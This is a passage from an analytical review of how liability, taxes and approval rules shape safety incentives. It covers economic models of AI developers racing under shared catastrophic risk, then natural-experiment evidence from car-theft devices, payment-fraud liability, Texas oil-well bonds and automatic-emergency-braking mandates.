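Guerreiro and colleagues' main objection to taxing developers for the harm they cause applies even to a developer that can pay in full. Suppose a product is worth 5 to its users but might do 100 of harm to the public. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 10%, and the developer puts it at 1%. If the tax equals the harm, the developer expects to pay 1 and releases the product, although the regulator expects society to lose 5 on balance. A tax ten times as large would correct for the developer's lower estimate, but the regulator would need to know that estimate to set the tax.

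The regulator could instead charge 10 in advance, based on its own estimate, which stops the release whatever the developer believes. However, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) found, in an earlier version of the paper, that such a tax may cause too much testing. An optimistic developer overestimates the value of a test because it expects the results to reassure the regulator and lower the next tax.

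Both versions recommend an approval process instead of a tax. The regulator first permits release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After seeing the test results, it permits wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. In the model, this process gives the best outcome for society without requiring the regulator to find out what the developer believes.

This conclusion holds only if withdrawal works. That is plausible for a chatbot running on the developer's own servers, much less plausible for a system whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, and not at all plausible for a test that causes a catastrophe. The model also defines the best outcome by society's beliefs about the risk. If the developer's beliefs turn out to be right instead, the process delays or blocks a useful product.

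### Racing when a catastrophe hits everyone

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, is an early argument that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety. The companies might all prefer that everyone be careful, but each risks losing ground if it is careful alone. Cooperation becomes easier if companies trust each other more, if a company loses less by being careful alone, or if they all lose more when nobody is careful. Askell and her colleagues did not build a formal model, so they could not say how strong the competitive pressure would be.

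The worst outcomes would harm developers too, which should make them more cautious. The newer models include this harm, but they differ on how much it reduces risk-taking.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom". In the model, doom hits every firm, including any that stayed out of the race, so self-preservation gives a firm less reason to stay out. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm that would suffer from a catastrophe anyway may as well take part and hope to win.

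Suppose a firm would lose 300 in a catastrophe. If it stays out of the race, its rivals still have a 40% chance of causing one, so the firm's expected loss is 120. If it joins, the chance rises to 42% and the expected loss from a catastrophe to 126. But the firm also gains a one in five chance of winning a prize of 100 if there is no catastrophe, which is worth 11.6 in expectation. This reduces its expected loss to 114.4, which is less than 120, so it joins, even though it would be better off if nobody raced.

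Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for firms only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, firms race even though the expected value is negative. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but below the critical number it can also lower the risk of doom, because some of the extra resources go to safety. They also find that adding firms makes the race riskier when a fixed pool of resources is split among them, because each firm then puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

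In this model, a firm that can credibly commit to a slower and safer course leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. That may help explain why AI executives ask for rules while racing each other. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development at the frontier, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want common rules simply to escape the pressure to cut corners. Critics suspect that the incumbents want protection from new competitors, and the public statements fit both explanations.

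### When shared danger is enough

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh identify conditions under which exposure does restrain developers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms continually choose how fast to develop, up to a top speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a slower constant speed *g*. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would ruin them. Firms can *race* at top speed or *pace* themselves by staying level with safety, where the risk is zero.

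Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate *α*, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at a smaller rate *β*. If both firms race instead of pacing, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − *g*, and their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the risk of disaster per unit of time is below this gain in profit growth, firms do better by racing and pacing cannot last. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses more profit growth, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress still lowers its profit. If the risk is above this larger loss, a leading firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

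When the risk is between the two limits, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, where the limits are 0.5 and 1. The risk in the example grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, but it is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9. Two firms that start level with safety each earn 16% more if both pace than if both race. But if its rival always races, a firm with a small lead earns about 1.5% less by slowing down until the rival catches up than by racing throughout. A firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in Kunreuther and Heal's game, where two firms decide whether to buy protection.

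In the pacing equilibrium, outsiders are perfectly safe even though neither firm cares about them. Their safety is a large inframarginal external benefit. This equilibrium requires the firms' own risk to be large enough. If the danger fell mainly on outsiders, the firms would keep racing.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, because firms give up less growth by matching its speed. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two limits to 0.1 and 0.2. But in this model, safety advances on its own and the firms pay nothing for it. Fudenberg and Koh explain when firms would wait for safety research but leave open who would pay for it.

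Pacing also requires firms to see what their rivals are doing. If each firm can observe only its rival's deployed models, which lag behind those in internal development, a firm could race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival reacted. When risk is high, pacing can be sustained however long the lag is. When risk is intermediate, it can be sustained only if the lag is short enough, and when risk is low, it fails however short the lag is. Placing an outside evaluator in each company could help by making progress visible sooner.

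Delayed observation is also a problem in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which presents a related model where a firm that stops developing can never start again. If firms see each other's moves immediately, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than a firm that wrongly assumes its rival will stay where it is. If firms learn late that a rival has stopped, they can go beyond that upper limit.

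### How much a prize for being first matters

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three developers, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future business of all three. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value at the end of the race.

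Suppose that slowing everyone down by a month would reduce the total danger by *V*. One of *N* developers that slows down alone reduces it by only *V*/*N*. That developer also pays two costs. It receives its reward a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate *r*, and its odds of winning get worse, which costs it *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Here *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value and *κ* measures how much a head start matters. The developer accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying by *N* gives

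*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

A common rule that bound all the developers would leave their odds unchanged and count the whole reduction in danger, so it would accept a month's delay whenever *V* ≥ *r*. Gan sets *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5. A racing developer then needs a month of delay to remove about 8.3% of hazard, 33 times as much as the common rule requires. The two forces can also be removed one at a time:

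| | Computing power spent on making models more capable | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each developer counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Within the model, the third row is good evidence for the argument from self-preservation. Each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates, yet still slows down enough to remove most of it. In the first row, exposure to the danger fails to restrain developers because the prize gives them a reason to hurry, and because counting only a third of the danger makes every private reason to hurry three times as strong relative to it.

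These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% starting probability comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that racing developers would put half of their computing power into research. That choice made the prize important, since nothing else in the model could explain such a fast race. The prize's estimated contribution to the extra risk depends on whether it is removed before or after the other cause, developers' failure to count danger to rivals, and averages 65% over the two orders. If the starting probability is 25%, the average falls to 44%, and the failure to count danger to rivals becomes the larger cause.

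The benefit of going slowly depends on safety researchers using the extra time well. If they learned nothing, slower development would only prolong the danger, and in Gan's model even a common rule would not set a slower pace.

A single cautious developer achieves less here than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others slow only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the rule would bring. Whether rivals slow down or speed up depends on the size of the prize. When three developers start from equal positions and one slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize is worth more than three times each developer's remaining business, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline is exactly at that boundary. Caution would therefore not spread between developers in every race, as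 it does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

The two models give more similar results for the effect of the number of competitors. In Gan's calculations, each developer puts 11% of its computing power into research when there are two developers, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the highest share the model allows, when there are four. Gan assumes here that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each additional developer adds its own danger instead, individual developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

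One unexpected result is that if all developers published every capability finding immediately, nobody could get ahead, so they would all slow to the speed the common rule would set. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and their publications also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

### Haste and low safety spending

A race between developers explains their haste more directly than their low spending on safety. Fudenberg and Koh treat safety progress as free, and Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power. Gan notes that a developer who could change that share would move computing power from customers to safety, because serving customers earns nothing in the model. Only Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive low safety spending from the race itself, by assuming that any added safety reduces speed.

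That assumption may be too strong. In the companion paper on dividing a developer's chips, Gan considers diverting computing power from customers to extra safety research. New capabilities then arrive on schedule, so the developer loses no ground to a rival. If customers give up about two months' worth of services over the 18-month period, and more of the safety work happens early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. But the developer would lose revenue that it may need to pay for its next model.

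More safety research can also encourage developers to go faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every racing developer uses for safety research from 5% to 25%, the developers increase the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all that remains. The probability of catastrophe still falls, to 54%, but with the same safety share and a common rule on speed it would fall to 4%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it can lower the risk without slowing the race.

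There is some experimental evidence that a competitor's position affects how careful it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a short, simplified race in which unsafe development depended on the opponent's behaviour and on who was ahead. These findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance. Players also risked disaster only for themselves, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been more or less careful if a disaster had hit their opponents too.

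## Natural experiments with theft devices, payment fraud and oil wells

Nobody can rerun an AI race with different incentives, so researchers who model one have to assume how strongly developers respond to danger. But incentives for safety have already changed in other fields. In a *natural experiment*, a change affects some people or places and not others for reasons largely unrelated to the outcome, so researchers can compare the two groups. Studies of car theft show who gains from a safety device. Studies of card fraud and oil drilling also show what businesses do when they have to pay for losses that used to fall on someone else.

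### A hidden tracker that protects other people's cars

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one, so LoJack makes its owner's car easier to recover but no less likely to attract a thief. But it makes car theft in general riskier for thieves. If 2% of the cars in a city carry LoJack, a joyrider who takes one car has a 2% chance of picking a tracked one. A professional who takes 100 cars a year has an 87% chance of picking at least one, and that car may lead the police to the workshop that strips stolen cars for parts.

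Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated how much LoJack protects people who don't have it. LoJack needed the cooperation of local police, so it entered one market at a time. It began in Massachusetts in 1986 and served 12 markets by the end of 1994, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). The data cover 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994. Ayres and Levitt could therefore compare theft in cities that had LoJack with those cities' earlier records and with theft in cities that did not yet have it.

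Comparing cities by the number of LoJacks sold would be misleading, because people buy more security where theft is common. *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides on Ayres and Levitt's study, gives an average of 18 thefts per 1,000 residents in the cities with LoJack and 12 across all 57 cities. To avoid this problem, Ayres and Levitt used the time since LoJack's launch in each city to predict the share of cars equipped with it, then examined how theft varied with the predicted share.

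Car theft fell sharply in central cities after LoJack arrived and more modestly in the rest of the state. The fall outside the cities is evidence that thieves were not simply moving to the suburbs, and other crimes did not change much. NBER estimates that every three LoJacks in a central city prevent one theft a year. It also reports that theft has fallen by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach since LoJack's launch, but those figures also include the effects of anything else that changed crime in those years.

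The average loss from a theft was about $4,000 without LoJack and $1,000 with it. Suppose a car has a 3% chance of being stolen in a year. LoJack then saves its owner and the owner's insurer 3% of $3,000, or $90 a year. It also prevents a third of a theft somewhere else, which saves other people about $1,300. The owner and insurer therefore get about 6% of the total benefit, in line with Ayres and Levitt's finding that their share was below 10%. *Property Is Theft*, a Slate column by the economist Steven Landsburg, puts the cost of LoJack at about $100 a year. At that price, the device costs the owner and insurer slightly more than it saves them, although the total benefit is about 14 times the cost.

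Ayres and Levitt estimated that an additional LoJack had brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost in areas with a lot of crime and very few LoJacks. The benefit of each additional device falls quickly as more cars carry one, so the ratio would not hold if half the cars in a city had LoJack. The period is also difficult to study because crime was changing rapidly for other reasons.

Ayres later had doubts about the assumption that cars with LoJack are no less likely to disappear than other cars. While riding with the police in New Haven, he saw LoJack lead them to a car that its owner had arranged to have "stolen" for the insurance money. The owner had bought it used and did not know about the transmitter. In *Freakonomics of Car Theft*, Ayres (2007) guessed that owners who do know about it are less likely to try this, which would make equipped cars less likely to disappear and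 raise the insurer's part of the benefit. But so few cars had LoJack that this effect could not explain much of the fall in theft.

Only about 2% of cars had LoJack five years after it entered a market. One would expect low uptake if owners captured only a small share of the benefit, but the study doesn't prove that this was the cause. It measured LoJack's effect on other people and didn't compare owners who captured different shares of the benefit. Some people may also not have bought LoJack because they had never heard of it or disliked paying $695 at the dealership.

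### Why insurance discounts did not close the gap

Insurers could have made LoJack more attractive by lowering premiums for drivers who installed it. Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, report that nine states required discounts for anti-theft devices, typically 15 to 20% off the part of the premium that covers theft. Massachusetts required at least 25% for a car with both an anti-theft device and a recovery system such as LoJack. If that part of the premium is $200, the minimum Massachusetts discount is worth $50 a year, a small fraction of LoJack's benefit to other car owners. Ayres and Levitt judged that the discounts were well below the optimal level.

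The usual explanation, that an insurer with 10% of the market receives only 10% of the benefit, is incomplete. In the example above, 10% of the external benefit is $130 a year, if insurance covers all the losses. Adding the $90 saved on the equipped car gives $220, so the insurer could have given LoJack away and still gained. Many states also prohibited large discounts, according to Landsburg. Insurers may also have doubted the size of the effect, or expected competition to pass the savings on to drivers.

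### The same tracker in Mexico

From 2001, Ford paid to install LoJack in selected new models in four Mexican states. Buyers paid nothing extra, and dealers advertised which models had it. Thieves could recognise those models even though the transmitter was hidden.

Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 and the number of cars of each model sold in each state. He compared theft in each group of cars with earlier theft in the same group, allowing for the trend in each state. He did not compare the four states with LoJack to the others because, if thieves moved to the other states, theft there would rise and the comparison would overstate LoJack's effect.

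| Group of cars | Thefts a year before LoJack | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped models in the four states | 247 | −119 |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 (not statistically significant) |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 (not statistically significant) |

Theft of the protected cars fell by 48%, and about 18% of the prevented thefts reappeared as thefts of the same models in other states. The increase was concentrated in states within 320 kilometres. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks thieves kept targeting the same models because of demand for spare parts, since a workshop that needs parts for a particular Ford has little use for a stolen Nissan.

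If every theft does the same harm and the last two rows are really zero, owners of protected cars avoided 119 thefts while society as a whole avoided 97, so the owners' share of the benefit was about 1.2. In the United States, LoJack owners received less than a tenth of the benefit because thieves had to assume that any car might have the device, whereas in Mexico thieves knew from the advertising which cars to avoid.

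The 18% estimate is uncertain. The margin of error for other models in the four states runs from about 760 fewer thefts a year to about 165 more. The lower end would mean that LoJack protected other cars on a large scale, as in the United States, and the upper end would mean that it moved more thefts than it prevented. The study also had only four states with LoJack, which makes precise estimates hard to trust. An earlier version, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), grouped the data differently and concluded that thieves had replaced most of the averted thefts by stealing other cars in neighbouring states.

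Hidden protection did help some people in Mexico. After a free first year, owners had to pay around $100 a year to keep the recovery service, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't tell who had stopped paying. Theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and 44% lower in the second, so the 40% who let the service lapse seem to have kept most of the protection without paying for it.

Ford had hoped the programme would help it sell more cars, but the equipped models did not gain market share, and Ford cancelled the programme in 2006 to cut costs. Unlike in the American case, the benefit went mainly to Ford's own customers. Ford paid for the programme but received almost none of the benefit, because it charged the same price throughout the country and gained no sales.

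Other security measures have had mixed effects on neighbours. Cook and MacDonald describe a 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers, which covered 102 evaluations of measures that make particular places or objects harder targets for crime. Crime moved elsewhere about as often as unprotected targets nearby became safer. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the direct reduction.

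### A mandatory device for every new car

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without the right key. The European Union required one in all new cars from October 1998. The share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998, far faster than other security features spread.

Manufacturers made the immobiliser standard equipment at different times for different models. van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this variation to compare thefts of 24 models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, allowing for each car's age, model and year of manufacture. They estimated that equipped cars had a 72% lower theft risk than unequipped ones. They also estimated that the risk for older cars without the device rose by 26%, and that the reduction after allowing for displacement was 46%.

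Those percentages are differences between logarithms, which are close to percentages only when they are small. The exact figures are a 51% lower risk, a 30% increase for older cars and a net reduction of 37%. The published article, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40%. The estimate for older cars is uncertain and is compatible with anything from almost no increase to an increase of about two thirds. Displacement becomes less important as owners scrap their old cars.

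An immobiliser cost about 50 euros, and preventing one theft took 34 of them, so each prevented theft cost about 1,700 euros. Estimates of the harm from a theft ranged from 5,000 to 12,000 euros. The mandate's benefits were therefore well above its costs, even after counting displacement.

The reason a mandate was necessary is less obvious. A Dutch car with a 0.5% chance of theft each year has about a 7% chance over its life. If a theft costs the owner 5,000 euros, halving that lifetime chance is worth about 180 euros, more than three times the price of the device. Van Ours and Vollaard found little sign of large benefits to other owners and concluded that people are bad at preparing for rare losses. Insurance may also have reduced demand, because an insured owner bears only part of the loss (moral hazard). The study can't separate these two explanations, because everyone who bought a new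 car got the device.

Immobilisers worked best on cheap cars, which joyriders tend to steal. The reduction in thefts of executive cars was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Professional thieves could steal the key or haul the car away on a truck, and after about ten years some learned to reprogram the car's electronics.

### Who pays for a fraudulent payment

If a bank customer denies making a cash withdrawal, either the customer or the bank bears the loss. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) and *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), both by the security engineer Ross Anderson, describe how the rules for this differed between countries. American banks had to refund the money unless they could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible without access to its records.

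Anderson concluded that British banks became careless and later suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. British banks often insisted that their systems could not be at fault. A bank that says this has little reason to investigate customers' complaints, and its dishonest employees have less reason to fear being caught.

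One objection to the American rule is that it invites customers to lie or be careless. Anderson cited an estimate that false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

The victims here were customers, but they could not see how secure a bank's cash machines were. A bank was therefore unlikely to attract business by improving them, and under the British rule it often avoided paying for security failures too.

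Anderson's comparison is better evidence of how liability works than of how large its effect is. Britain and the United States differ in many ways besides the burden of proof, and Anderson relied heavily on individual cases, including disputes in which he advised customers. He had no fraud figures from before and after a change in the rule.

In October 2015, the American card networks changed who bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit card in a shop. Until then, the bank that issued the card usually bore it, but the shop decided whether to buy a terminal that could read chips, which are much harder to copy than magnetic stripes. Under the new rule, a shop without a chip terminal generally bore the loss if the genuine card had a chip, so buying a terminal now protected the shop itself.

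Visa counted about 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.1 million in December 2018. Losses from counterfeit cards at merchants that had upgraded fell 76% over that period. Some shops would have bought new terminals anyway, and banks were issuing chip cards at the same time, so the rule was not the only cause of these changes. Fuel pumps, which were expensive to replace, had a later deadline that the networks eventually extended to 2021.

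Fraud also moved online, where a chip does not help. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) estimated fraud in person and at a distance:

| | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud in person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −$0.77 billion |
| Fraud online, by phone or by post | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +$1.17 billion |

American online retail sales also rose by about 15% in 2016. If remote fraud had grown at the same rate, it would have increased by $0.51 billion. That leaves $0.66 billion of the increase to explain, which is close to the amount by which in-person fraud fell. This calculation is rough, because remote fraud had been rising for years and large thefts of card data would have increased it anyway. But it suggests much more displacement than LoJack caused in Mexico. Online sellers usually bore the losses from remote fraud,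 and chip terminals did not protect them.

### Oil drillers that had to insure

When an oil well stops producing, someone has to plug it, or oil and salty water may leak into the ground. A small operator can go bankrupt and leave the job to the state, an example of the judgment-proof problem in accident theory. A 2001 Texas law addressed this by requiring operators to post a bond or buy similar cover for damage beyond their own assets.

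Suppose a driller has a 5% chance of causing $200,000 of damage but owns only $20,000. A $3,000 precaution that halves the risk would reduce the driller's own expected loss by only $500. If the driller must insure against the whole loss, at a premium equal to the expected damage, the precaution lowers the premium from $10,000 to $5,000, which more than covers its cost. The premium falls only if the insurer notices the precaution. According to the American Economic Association, the Texas insurers looked at a driller's ability to pay for environmental damage and at its safety record.

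Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared how small and large operators changed after the law. Large operators could already pay for most of the damage they might do, so the law should have affected them much less. Small operators' environmental outcomes improved substantially, and they produced less. Most of their lost production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have been doing more harm than good.

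An earlier version of the paper estimated that the law immediately drove out roughly one producer in twenty. Most of these were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Some of the improvement therefore came from careless firms leaving, and some may have come from other firms becoming more careful. The distinction matters little to people who drink the groundwater, but it matters for predicting how a similar rule would affect an industry with only a few firms, all of them large.

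The comparison could also be biased because small and large drillers tend to work different kinds of wells, and small firms may respond more strongly to oil prices. Still, this is the best evidence in the group on how firms respond when they must bear the cost of harm to outsiders, because the law directly changed how much of that cost they bore and the firms it affected least provide a comparison.

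The Texas bonds are too small to cover the full cost of cleanup. The required amount depends mainly on the number of wells, and an operator with 100 wells can meet the requirement with $250,000, or $2,500 a well. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that Texas holds $565 million in bonds, about 1.5% of the projected $37.9 billion cost of plugging and cleaning up its wells. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes bankruptcies that left behind waves of abandoned wells despite the bonds. A modest bond can drive out the least reliable firms and still leave the state to pay when a larger one fails.

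### Frequent losses and rare catastrophes

The Texas law and the card networks' rule support the claim that businesses take more care when they bear more of the harm. Both dealt with losses that happened often enough to be counted. A shop could see its fraud losses every month, and an insurer could look up a driller's record. The British banks also had a chance to correct their carelessness, because the waves of fraud that followed it eventually forced them to improve.

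An AI catastrophe might happen once or never. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of one from 1% a year to 0.5%. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 20 years is then 90%, compared with 82% without the safeguard. Going 20 years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the safeguard worked. In Mexico, by contrast, the fall from 247 thefts a year to 128 was far too large to be due to chance. An insurer or regulator that wants to reward the AI safeguard would have to judge it by tests and expert opinion, and a developer could have an incentive to do well on the tests without becoming safer.

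The size of the loss matters too. A driller's bond can cover a typical leak, and a shop can pay for a counterfeit purchase. Neither case involved a loss larger than the whole industry could pay.

Scams and routine cyberattacks that use AI models are more like card fraud, because they cause many separate losses and banks and insurers already count much of the damage. If AI companies had to pay part of it, researchers might be able to measure how the companies responded and whether criminals switched to less guarded models. But the card networks' records showed, for each disputed purchase, whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal could read it. Similar records would be hard to produce for AI, because the victim of a scam usually doesn't know which model wrote the message or whether a better safeguard would have stopped it.

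## Vehicle safety records and the braking mandate

Car crashes are far better documented than AI-assisted scams. Each car has an identification number that can be used to look up its equipment, police write reports on crashes, and regulators test how well new models brake. Car safety features also differ in whom they protect. A lane-departure warning mainly protects the people in the car, while a soft bonnet that gives way on impact protects only pedestrians. If carmakers respond mostly to what buyers will pay for, lane-departure warnings should spread sooner than soft bonnets.

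### Driver assistance in Texas

In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) studied a bundle of driver-assistance features that includes AEB, adaptive cruise control, lane-departure warnings and blind-spot protection. They combined Texas vehicle registrations from 2010 to 2018 with police crash reports, so their data include cars that never crashed.

People who buy cars with driver assistance may be more careful drivers anyway. To get around this, Maheshri and colleagues compared trim levels, which are versions of the same model with different equipment. The most expensive Acura MDX got driver assistance in model year 2015, the middle version got it in 2018, and the cheapest never got it during the period studied. If the top version starts to crash less than the others from model year 2015, driver assistance is the likely reason, because buyers have dozens of other reasons to choose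 that version, such as leather seats.

| Crashes involving equipped vehicles | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All single-vehicle crashes | −14% |
| All multi-vehicle crashes | −11% |
| Fatal single-vehicle crashes | −32% |
| Fatal multi-vehicle crashes | −1% (anything from −22% to +28%) |

The comparison would still be misleading if safer drivers had switched to the top versions once driver assistance arrived. Maheshri and colleagues found little sign of this. The new buyers were similar in age and income to earlier ones, and households that later bought equipped cars had crash rates similar to one another's before the purchase. The data show which versions offered driver assistance but, where it was optional, not which buyers chose it. The study also can't separate the effect of AEB from that of the other features in the bundle. Lane-departure warnings may account for much of the fall in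 fatal single-vehicle crashes, for example by waking a drowsy driver before the car leaves the road.

### Who gains from driver assistance

Owners of equipped cars and their passengers appear at first to get most of the benefit. The large fall in deaths is in single-vehicle crashes, and Maheshri and colleagues conclude that the external benefits are probably modest. There are several reasons to doubt that the study can settle the question.

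Maheshri and colleagues compare the crash records of cars with and without driver assistance. When an equipped car brakes in time to avoid hitting an unequipped one, both cars benefit, so part of the benefit improves the comparison group's record and is left out of the estimate. They acknowledge this bias and argue that it is small because few cars on the road had driver assistance. But a small effect on the average unequipped car can add up to a large benefit across millions of them. Ayres and Levitt avoided this problem in their study of LoJack by measuring theft in whole cities.

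The two results for fatal crashes are also less different than they look. The margin of error around the 32% runs from roughly 15% to 45%, so a true reduction of about 20% in both kinds of crash would fit the data. The 11% fall in multi-vehicle crashes must also have helped some people in other cars. Maheshri and colleagues give this little weight because fatal crashes make up most of the cost of accidents. But for AEB, prevented deaths account for slightly less than half of the estimated benefit in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the rule in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made AEB compulsory in the United States.

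The Texas study is good evidence that driver assistance makes equipped cars safer for their owners. It gives no separate estimate for pedestrians, and it is weak evidence about how the technology affects anyone other than owners.

### The 2016 pledge

In 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to make AEB standard on nearly all their vehicles. NHTSA brokered the deal with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), each company agreed to equip at least 95% of its vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded by 2023, and 95% of those weighing up to 10,000 pounds by 2026.

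The 20 carmakers kept their promise. About 90% of new light vehicles had AEB by 2022, and on 2 December 2026 IIHS announced that Stellantis had become the last company to meet the second target. Only five of the 20 make vehicles in the heavier group for the American market.

The pledge was not very demanding, however. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, a system had to slow the car by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. A car that approached a stationary vehicle at 25 mph and hit it at 15 mph would pass. Most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph, and the pledge did not require systems to brake for pedestrians.

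The heaviest vehicles also got three extra years, although David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says AEB is especially important for them because of the danger they pose to other road users. A company could meet the second target while leaving many of its heavy vehicles without AEB, if enough of its lighter ones had it. We would expect such terms if carmakers cared mainly about protection that buyers value, but there are other possible explanations, such as the longer time between redesigns of work trucks.

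Carmakers made the pledge knowing that NHTSA could impose a rule if they did nothing, so part of their private benefit may have come from delaying that rule rather than from market demand.

### The 2024 standard

Congress ordered a rule anyway in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. It gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. The difference from the pledge is large:

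| | 2016 pledge | 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow down by 5 or 10 mph in tests at up to 25 mph | Avoid contact in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid contact with a test mannequin, by day and in the dark |
| Highest speed at which AEB must react | 25 mph | 90 mph for a vehicle ahead, 45 mph for a pedestrian |

The car must avoid contact at up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too weakly, and at up to 50 mph if the driver doesn't brake at all. The tests in the dark matter because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen after dark.

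NHTSA estimated what each year's new vehicles would prevent over their lifetimes if they met the standard:

| | People in vehicles (rear-end crashes) | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 124 | 238 |
| Non-fatal injuries prevented | 21,649 | 2,672 |

Pedestrians make up two thirds of the lives saved but only about a ninth of the injuries prevented. NHTSA also combined deaths and injuries into "equivalent lives", which give a serious injury more weight than a bruise. It did this for several versions of the rule:

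| Version of the rule | Equivalent lives saved a year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for vehicles ahead | 314–388 | $3.4–4.3 billion |
| The same, plus pedestrians by day | 384–473 | $4.2–5.3 billion |
| The same, plus pedestrians in the dark (the chosen version) | 517–638 | $5.8–7.3 billion |
| The same, plus pedestrians in the path of a turning car | 555–684 | $4.2–5.7 billion |

By this measure, pedestrians get about 39% of the benefit of the chosen version. The external share is higher, because the vehicle occupants who benefit include people in the car ahead, who didn't buy the system. NHTSA does not say how many of the 124 lives saved are in the car with the system and how many are in the car ahead.

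Also protecting pedestrians from turning cars would save more lives, but NHTSA assumed this would require two more cameras per car, and their cost would reduce the net benefit.

### Why carmakers had not already done it

One possible explanation is that carmakers get too little private benefit from stronger braking. NHTSA expected this to be a particular problem for pedestrian AEB because it protects "someone other than a vehicle occupant", and warned that pedestrian AEB might not spread at the same rate as ordinary AEB. NHTSA had no figures to back up this prediction.

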